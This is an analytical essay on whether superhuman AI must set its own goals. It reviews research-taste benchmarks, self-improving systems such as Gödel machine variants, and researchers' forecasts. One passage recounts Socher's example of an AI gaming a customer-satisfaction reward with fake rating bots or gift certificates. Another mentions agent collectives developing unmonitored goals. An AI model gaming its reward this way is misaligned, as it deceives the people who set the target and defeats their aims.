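Claude Opus 5.5 did best, averaging 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost about $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' average has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

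These models were at grade 2 of goal autonomy, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, supplied the data and gave the models a score to raise. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid how they calculated the score. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 then fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. However, four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never attempted the harder version.

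The models nearly always responded by making their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data as a test, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. So a model can devise its own measure of success while pursuing a goal that people chose.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, takes TasteVal as a sign that AI systems are developing the creative intuitions of good scientists. I think this overstates the results. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access compare 540 of the tested models' submissions with the published literature. Some followed an existing recipe, others combined known parts in a new way, and a few modified a part. None of these submissions, nor any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, contained a part that was new to the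 literature.

The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known parts, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified a part. Opus 5.5 therefore beat them by making better use of known methods. That skill is valuable, but statement 3 is about a different one. Also, nobody has much reason to invent something when given forty hours on one chip.

Anthropic found a similar strength in safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already identified these failures and worked out how to measure them, which is often a large part of the research.

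### Noticing what matters

Models seem weaker at judging their results. If a change raises a score from 70.0 to 70.4, but repeating the same experiment can move the score by half a point, the improvement may be luck. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement that was smaller. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

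Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found related weaknesses when it gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard the group expects of its employees. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

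Epoch's staff had chosen the tasks, but freedom to choose other tasks wouldn't have fixed these faults, because a researcher who settles for a first attempt at an assigned question will probably also settle for the first question that comes to mind.

### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published in the same month as Anthropic's work on automated researchers, reported a less favorable result. It tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart.

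Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than chance. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

Models disagreed with the experts partly because they didn't follow the instructions. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to test defences against a new kind of attack. The judges were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so when both proposals answered the same one. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. Its overall score implies that it agreed on only about four of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change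 a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points.

People don't do especially well at this either. Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues explain that agreement became clearly better than chance only among strongly confident judgements made after discussion. The 77% figure therefore describes how people do on pairs that the designers chose for their clarity.

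A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to think. The researchers spent 90 minutes reading each batch of 15 proposals and 60 minutes discussing it, or ten minutes per proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. More time might help both, but it wouldn't fix a deeper limit of the test. Nobody carried out the research, so a model would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts even if it was right.

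### Coming up with questions

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing and had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

A language model first summarises each paper and proposal in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A part of a human paper counts as covered if it agrees with the same part of at least one of the five most similar proposals. Two papers may easily share a type of contribution but will seldom share a plan, so rarer agreements count for more. If a fraction $p$ of human papers agree on some part with a similar human paper, that part gets the weight

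$$w=-\log_2 p.$$

A part that half of the papers agree on has a weight of 1, and a part that a sixteenth of them agree on has a weight of 4.

Human papers cover only 11–14% of each other's ideas by this measure. The models averaged about 18% of that level, covering about 2% of the ideas in the human papers. They still fell short of the human level when they produced up to 17 times as many proposals.

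The models much more often identified the problems and motivations that researchers took up than the concrete approaches they used. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is more in turning a direction into something researchers would go on to do than in finding one. This counts against citing these models as evidence that choosing what to work on is the hard part.

A test that rewards matching what a community did is also questionable, since an original researcher would often fail it. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing who wrote them. The experts rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper. This suggests that most of the unmatched ideas were weak rather than ahead of their time. However, the human authors could respond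 to events in 2026 that the models couldn't know about, and the models included cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

A test in political science had nearly the opposite result. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of American politics. Graders who didn't know the source of each study compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist who had supervised Hall. They judged which study would answer its own question more convincingly and which would teach people more about something important.

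GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, while almost all the models released in 2026 won that comparison. The 2026 models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of history or law affects one group but not a similar one. Most still lost to Snyder on the importance of their questions.

The two studies may disagree because "approach" means something different in each. A good design in political science often applies a known type of natural experiment to a new case, while a new approach in computing may have to be a method that nobody has tried. Models are good at applying known designs to new cases, as TasteVal also suggests. If so, they may be weak at originality in general, which would affect their questions in political science and their methods in computing.

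Hall and Myers also suggest that there may be no stable standard for a model to meet, because their human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. They wonder whether people value a research question partly because a person asked it. If so, an AI could keep losing this comparison even if it were no worse at producing knowledge.

### When agents choose their own topics

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI presented in 2024, proposes research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. People give it a broad topic and a working program to start from, and a language model that imitates a conference reviewer scores the papers. This puts it at grade 3. Chen and colleagues observe in their survey of self-improving AI that automated researchers tend to produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to check.

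IdeaTaste includes a comparison that shows what happens when agents also choose the topic. In one version, each agent gets a topic and chooses a problem within it, much like the AI Scientist. In another, the agent knows only the general field. The figures here are for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in the field of machine learning systems:

| Who chose the topic | Variety of literature cited | Ideas in human papers covered |
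|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| The researchers' program | 14.1% | 2.3% |
| Human authors of the 2026 papers | 13.5% | 13.6% |

When the agents chose their own reading, they kept returning to the same sources. Assigning them topics in proportion to how often each appeared in the literature, with extra weight on recent years, made their reading as varied as human researchers'. Letting them choose from a map of the field did not have this effect, so their narrow reading wasn't only due to not knowing what else was there. Assigned topics also increased variety for other models, but didn't always bring their ideas closer to human ones.

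This resembles what happened when models took over the choices on Picbreeder. A thousand copies of one model vary less than a thousand people do because the copies have the same habits. A human assignment can supply some of the missing variety, at least with the models in this test.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Some systems change their own code instead of choosing research topics. They are based on computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Practical versions test each change rather than proving its benefit.

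The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own program. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, picks one, modifies it and tests the result on programming problems. Its success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20% to 50%. In separate experiments, the agent did worse when the researchers removed the archive, so that it always had to build on its latest version, and when they stopped the part that writes the modifications from improving.

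The archive preserves stepping stones, as MAP-Elites and POET do. But people chose the programming problems, and the goal for every version was to pass the tests for those problems.

HyperAgents extended the method to tasks other than coding and let the agent rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself. Here too, removing the archive or the self-improvement reduced the agent's performance. People still chose the tasks and how to score them, so the agent had no more freedom to choose its goals than before.

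Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, took the next step and let the evaluators change. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The system evolves agents that write things, such as computer code, mathematical proofs or scientific papers, alongside evaluators that judge them. It works in stages:

1. One evaluator stays fixed for the whole stage and grades the agents' work.
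2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on examples that people have labelled, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the stage, the best rival takes over only if it does better on those examples than the current evaluator.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it doesn't mix two standards.

The comparison with human labels limits how far the evaluators can drift. Let $Q(e)$ be the true accuracy of evaluator $e$ on the labelled examples, and suppose that each estimate of it is off by at most $\eta$. If the evaluator with the highest estimate takes over, then

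$$Q(e_{\text{new}})\ge Q(e_{\text{old}})-2\eta.$$

If the estimates are accurate to within two percentage points, a replacement can't lower the evaluator's agreement with the labels by more than four points. The evaluator could still make mistakes on new kinds of work that the labels don't cover.

The changing evaluators helped. The system's best agent solved 82.1% of a set of software tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with fixed evaluation. In paper writing, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers instead of 21.8%, though human reviewers might accept fewer. Because reviewers had been too lenient towards AI-written papers, Iacob and colleagues also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting ones that earlier reviewers had accepted.

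People controlled what made an evaluator good, even though the system appears to revise its own standards. They supplied the labels, chose the rule for replacing evaluators and decided that reviewers should become stricter. Because the test changed while still serving an old aim, I'd place the system at grade 2 for coding and at most grade 3 for papers.

In another experiment, Iacob and colleagues compared a static task with a curriculum. Agents wrote the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The search scored them on how well the robot learned to walk, and the final test was whether their reward functions could teach it to jump. Three of five searches produced a jumping robot when the walking task stayed the same. All five did when the researchers put a gradually larger obstacle in the robot's path, and the average score on the final test was 19% higher.

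The difference in success could easily be luck. If two of ten searches fail, both failures will fall in the same group by chance 44% of the time. The curriculum also used about 11% more computing. People designed the sequence of obstacles, so if the result holds up, it is evidence for a well-chosen curriculum, not for self-set goals.

These systems are fairly typical of the field. Nearly all the papers Chen and colleagues surveyed describe improving a system against a fixed outside standard, usually with people checking the outcome. Very few describe a system that changes its own standard without human review.

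### Two readings of the same weakness

A defender of statement 3 can say that these results are just what the claim predicts. Developers have trained models on problems that other people chose, so the models have become excellent at solving problems and remain poor at finding them. If that continues, human choices will hold back everything else. Suppose people spend a tenth of a project's time choosing the problem, and machines do the rest a hundred times faster. The whole project goes only

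$$\frac{1}{0.1+0.9/100}\approx 9.2$$

times faster, and no improvement in the machines' part could raise that above ten.

I think this is a good argument for wanting machines that can choose problems. An AI that was worse than people at such a central part of research would also hardly count as superhuman in general. But an AI can choose problems well without having its own goals. A scientist who selects grant applications for a cancer charity needs excellent taste and uses it for the charity's purpose. All of these tests score a machine's choices by human preferences or by what human researchers did, so a model with a perfect score would have shown that it can choose on people's behalf.

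The other interpretation is that people can keep choosing the problems, because AI has achieved so much on problems people chose. The mathematical proofs of 2026 answered questions people had asked, and the automated safety researchers beat experts on failures people had defined. Better solvers also make a poor choice of problem matter less, since a laboratory can try a hundred questions and drop the ones that lead nowhere.

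This reading assumes that people choose well, but the researchers in TASTE barely agreed with each other until they had talked. Success on well-chosen problems is also weak evidence about fields where good questions are scarce. And if solving problems comes to take very little time and money, a laboratory that insists on having people choose them may have to wait for those choices.

On both readings, present models are poor at choosing problems. The readings differ on what it would take to fix that, which gives a way to test them. If models trained only on human-set targets become as good at choosing questions as they already are at designing studies, an AI doesn't need goals of its own to acquire research taste. The jump in study design that Hall and Myers saw in 2026 shows how quickly such a skill can appear. If question choice stays poor for several more generations while other skills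 improve, and then improves in systems that set their own goals, the defenders will have a much stronger case.

A direct experiment would give three groups of agents the same model and the same computing budget. Experts would choose the first group's problems. The second group would choose its own problems to serve a purpose set by people, such as understanding ageing, and the third would pursue whatever it judged worthwhile. To support statement 3, the third group would have to outperform both others, even when they worked on equally varied problems. If the second group did just as well as the third, machines would need to choose the problems, but people could still set the goals.

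Deciding which group chose better work would be difficult. Counting citations after a year would favour fashionable work, and a panel of experts would favour work that suited its own tastes. Cao and Yang's verifier gap also applies, since the most valuable results might be ones that no current judge can recognise. The comparison would probably have to run for years and count what other researchers built on each group's results.

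## Forecasts and positions of researchers and companies

Present models are poor at choosing problems, but nobody has built a superhuman AI yet, so the case that one would need to set its own goals rests partly on expert judgement. This is weak evidence, especially since several of the experts have founded companies based on their views. But it includes two predictions that are now old enough to check.

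### Two forecasts

Clune predicted in 2019 that hand-designed AI would probably be better "in the near to middle term", but that learned systems would eventually far surpass it. The first part was right. The leading language models still descend from the transformer, a type of network that Google researchers designed in 2017, and people also designed the methods used to train them.

Clune listed dozens of building blocks that researchers on the manual path might have to invent, including planning algorithms and causal reasoning, and thought that combining them might take something like the Apollo programme. Language models came from the manual path, but they learned some ability to plan and to reason about causes from their training data. This fits Clune's broader view that learning replaces hand design, even though he expected the manual path to fall behind.

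The second part of the forecast has no date, so it can't yet be proven wrong. One piece of evidence that it is coming true is a report Anthropic commissioned from METR, which evaluates AI models. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved twice as fast in the past year as before. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. If that share is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

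Anthropic removed the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The report also appeared about two weeks before the company's planned stock market launch, in which it hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion. Even if the estimate is right, it describes machines speeding up design work that people largely direct. This is closer to the manual path, with less manual labour, than to an algorithm that produces intelligence from scratch.

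Hughes and colleagues predicted in 2024 that scaling up models on passively collected data would soon stop producing gains. Developers changed their methods before this prediction could be tested. In September of that year, OpenAI released o1, a language model it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and other companies followed. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use machine-made reinforcement learning tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as general training on text, or more.

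Developers would have shifted toward reinforcement learning if passive data had stopped helping, or if it still helped but gave less improvement for the same money. To find out which happened, someone would have to train a model with a 2026 budget on passive data alone. Hughes and colleagues were right about the direction of the field, but the plateau they predicted for passive data remains untested, as does their prediction that superhuman AI will require open-ended methods, since nobody has built a superhuman AI.

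### Why both sides can claim reinforcement learning

Supporters of open-endedness can fairly call the shift to reinforcement learning a move toward their approach. Hughes and colleagues listed reinforcement learning and task generation among their routes to open-ended AI and counted AlphaGo as open-ended. A model that keeps finding new proofs mathematicians can learn from would count for the same reason.

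Supporters of human-set goals can point out that human experts design tasks used to train AI models. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the blogger invertedpassion (2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that makes these tasks. To teach a model about cross-border leveraged buyouts, in which an investor buys a foreign company mostly with borrowed money, a data company hires an expert. The expert designs a simulated workplace with documents and spreadsheets, and decides what counts as success. AI developers buy thousands of these environments. AI agents are starting to help make them and could, for example, interview the expert.

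The two sides are answering different questions. One side addresses whether a model has to learn from its own attempts, and the other addresses who has to choose the goal of those attempts. The success of reinforcement learning suggests that learning from attempts helps a great deal. But in the buyout example, a person chose the task and the standard, so the success of this training doesn't support statement 3, that an AI must choose its own goals.

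### The bet on open-ended algorithms

Some of the researchers behind the open-endedness argument are now putting it into practice. Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, and Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, usually called Recursive. Its chief executive is Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce. The company launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million from investors, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026).

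Recursive expects the "fastest path to superintelligence" to be AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. It argues that evolution and human culture both keep an archive of interestingly different discoveries, build new ones on old ones, and have no ceiling. It says the science of AI works the same way, except that people have made the discoveries until now. Rocktäschel also worries that people can't keep up. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, he borrows the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to absorb.

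Calling a path the "fastest" is a weaker claim than calling it the "only" one, so Recursive could be right even if statement 3 is false. Recursive's claim is also more confident than Clune's forecast in 2019, when he was highly uncertain which path would win.

The company's results so far come from fixed targets. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, tests it and uses the result to choose the next experiment, all "for a target objective". It beat the previous best result on three tests:

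| Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small language model in five minutes (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Train a small language model to a set standard (seconds) | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| Speed up 235 programs for AI chips (1 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The researchers chose these tests partly because the scores are clear and cheating is fairly easy to prevent. On the first task, the system also did well when it started from a deliberately basic program, reaching 0.9344. Dozens of people and hundreds of AI agents working together had set the previous best. Recursive acknowledges that the models in its system may already have learned many of the published techniques.

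A few months later, the company used the system to help build Flint, a coding model small enough for a laptop. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* describes one unexpected step, in which the system went against common practice by storing the network's final layer with only four bits per number, then found a way to recover the lost accuracy. People had already decided that Flint should be fast and good at coding, so the system was working at grade 2 of goal autonomy.

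Socher presents this arrangement as a safety feature. "We define the rewards, we define the environments," he told an audience in December, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*. He also said that an AI told to raise customer satisfaction scores could create a million bots that give top ratings. If told to use only real customers, it could hand out a $1,000 gift certificate on every call. His example shows how such rewards can go wrong and why people may have to revise a target repeatedly, but a machine that chose its own target would not necessarily choose one that benefits customers either.

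In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune explains that he thinks self-improving AI is inevitable and that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. He also wants to use open-ended search to make AI safer, for instance by finding a wide range of prompts that make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the weaknesses.

Recursive's founders have a financial interest in the answer. Besides the $650 million, the company has a $410 million computing deal, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*. Similarly, Jeff Dean and three other prominent Google researchers left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop, which *Beyond superintelligence* describes as a bet on AI that improves how AI is made. These commitments show that the founders are sincere, but they also make it harder for them to change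 their minds.

### The bet on experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. They want rewards to come from the measurable effects of actions in the world, rather than from a person judging in advance whether an action looks good, as often happens today. The paper is more specific about where rewards come from than "Reward Is Enough", which Silver also co-wrote.

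One of their examples is a user who wants to get fitter. The agent's reward could combine the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The user's goal guides a second process that selects and weights these measurements. If the agent put too much weight on steps and the user complained of sore knees, the system would adjust the weights.

In terms of Colas and colleagues' two-part definition of a goal, the user supplies the aim, and the machine works out much of how to measure progress towards it. So even a machine that writes its own reward function can be working towards someone else's goal.

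The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain how to choose which observations become rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict, as when a longer run means less sleep. This is a serious omission, because a system that chooses its own measurements could drift away from what the user wanted. But the problem is how to serve the user's goal, and letting the agent pick a different goal wouldn't solve it.

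Their forecast looks accurate so far. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 went beyond what human experts had managed, and the growing share of computing that goes into reinforcement learning fits their prediction of learning "mostly from experience". But the leading models are still trained first on human text, and their developers haven't published enough to show how much of the models' ability came from that text and how much from reinforcement learning. Silver also has a stake in the answer, because he left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly around $1 billion, according to *Learning from experience* (2026).

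### Several routes, and one without agents

Genewein and colleagues, who wrote their paper at Google DeepMind, don't pick a winner. They describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time:

- **Scaling.** Better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms multiply the available computing by about 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 a year, or roughly ten times. Millions of fast human-level AIs might together be superintelligent even if none of them was.
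- **New methods.** Researchers might replace today's networks or ways of training them, which is the hardest route to predict.
- **Groups of agents.** Specialised AIs could cooperate as people do in a company, with faster communication.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI could speed up the research that produces better AI.

None of these routes depends on an AI choosing its own goals. For example, a company with a million AI researchers could assign work to all of them. Genewein and colleagues also do not include self-set goals among the ingredients they think today's models still lack, such as the ability to keep learning after training and to make reliable decisions in interactive environments.

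A group of AI agents working together could develop goals that nobody set. Philosophers of group agency hold that an organisation can have motives distinct from those of its members, and a fully automated corporation might too. But those goals would be a by-product of how the agents worked together. People would need to monitor them whether or not they made the group more capable.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that models trained on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones. They think a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to work out general relativity. To get past such a barrier, a system might have to form concepts from raw sensor data and test them against the physical world. People could still direct that learning and testing.

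Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, questions whether a very capable AI has to be an agent. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories that explain observations, and another would use these theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. The system would have no goals in the world and would not act on it. Researchers could ask which experiment would best distinguish two theories, then decide whether to run it. The system could also estimate the risk that another AI's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if that risk was too high.

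A Scientist AI that outperformed people across science would count against statement 3 even more clearly than an agent with a target set by people, because it wouldn't pursue goals at all. An obvious objection is that discovery requires action. If people must approve and run every experiment, a rival that acts for itself may learn faster. If a laboratory carries out the system's suggestions automatically, the combination behaves much like an agent. Human approval might add little delay in fields where experiments take months, but it could add a lot in computer science. The proposal is also largely untested, while the record-setting systems of 2026 were mostly agents. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop the idea, so he has a stake in it too, though no prospect of a large financial return.

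### Open-ended search that people steer

Hughes and colleagues favour a middle course, in which people guide an open-ended system. They think guidance matters for usefulness as well as safety. In a field as broad as mathematics, an unguided system could spend its time on obscure theorems. Similarly, the theorem writer in the Lean experiment filled its problems with strings of alternatives when it wasn't rewarded for relevance.

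In rough outline, their combined proposals have people tell the system which results they find interesting, as Picbreeder's visitors did by clicking on pictures. Since people can't judge everything, a model inside the system, the "proxy observer", predicts what they would find new and worth learning, as the language model did in *OMNI*. The system must also alert people to unexpected and possibly important results, and ideally explain them.

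The last step is the hardest. Suppose a system produces 1,000 results a day and a mathematician can assess 20. The proxy observer then has to reject 98% of them without human review. Because it learned from past human judgements, it may do worst on a result that is important for a reason nobody has thought of before. Showing the mathematician a few results that the proxy rated poorly would help catch such mistakes, but would take up some of the 20 places.

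Hughes and colleagues admit that steering of this kind remains an unsolved problem. Engineers can change the reward of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, but an open-ended system often has no well-defined objective to change and is unpredictable by design. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman treated the tension between control and creativity as a research question, and left open how much a given amount of control would reduce creativity.

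Later experiments suggest that a little steering can even increase variety, at least with current models. Human questions kept R-Few's self-written problems varied, and the agents in *IdeaTaste* read more widely when they were assigned topics.

These were short runs with modest models, and people mostly gave guidance at the start. A fuller test would let people redirect a system several times over months and measure whether its results stayed new and learnable after each change. It would also compare the system with an unsteered copy given the same computing power, to show how much the steering had limited the results.
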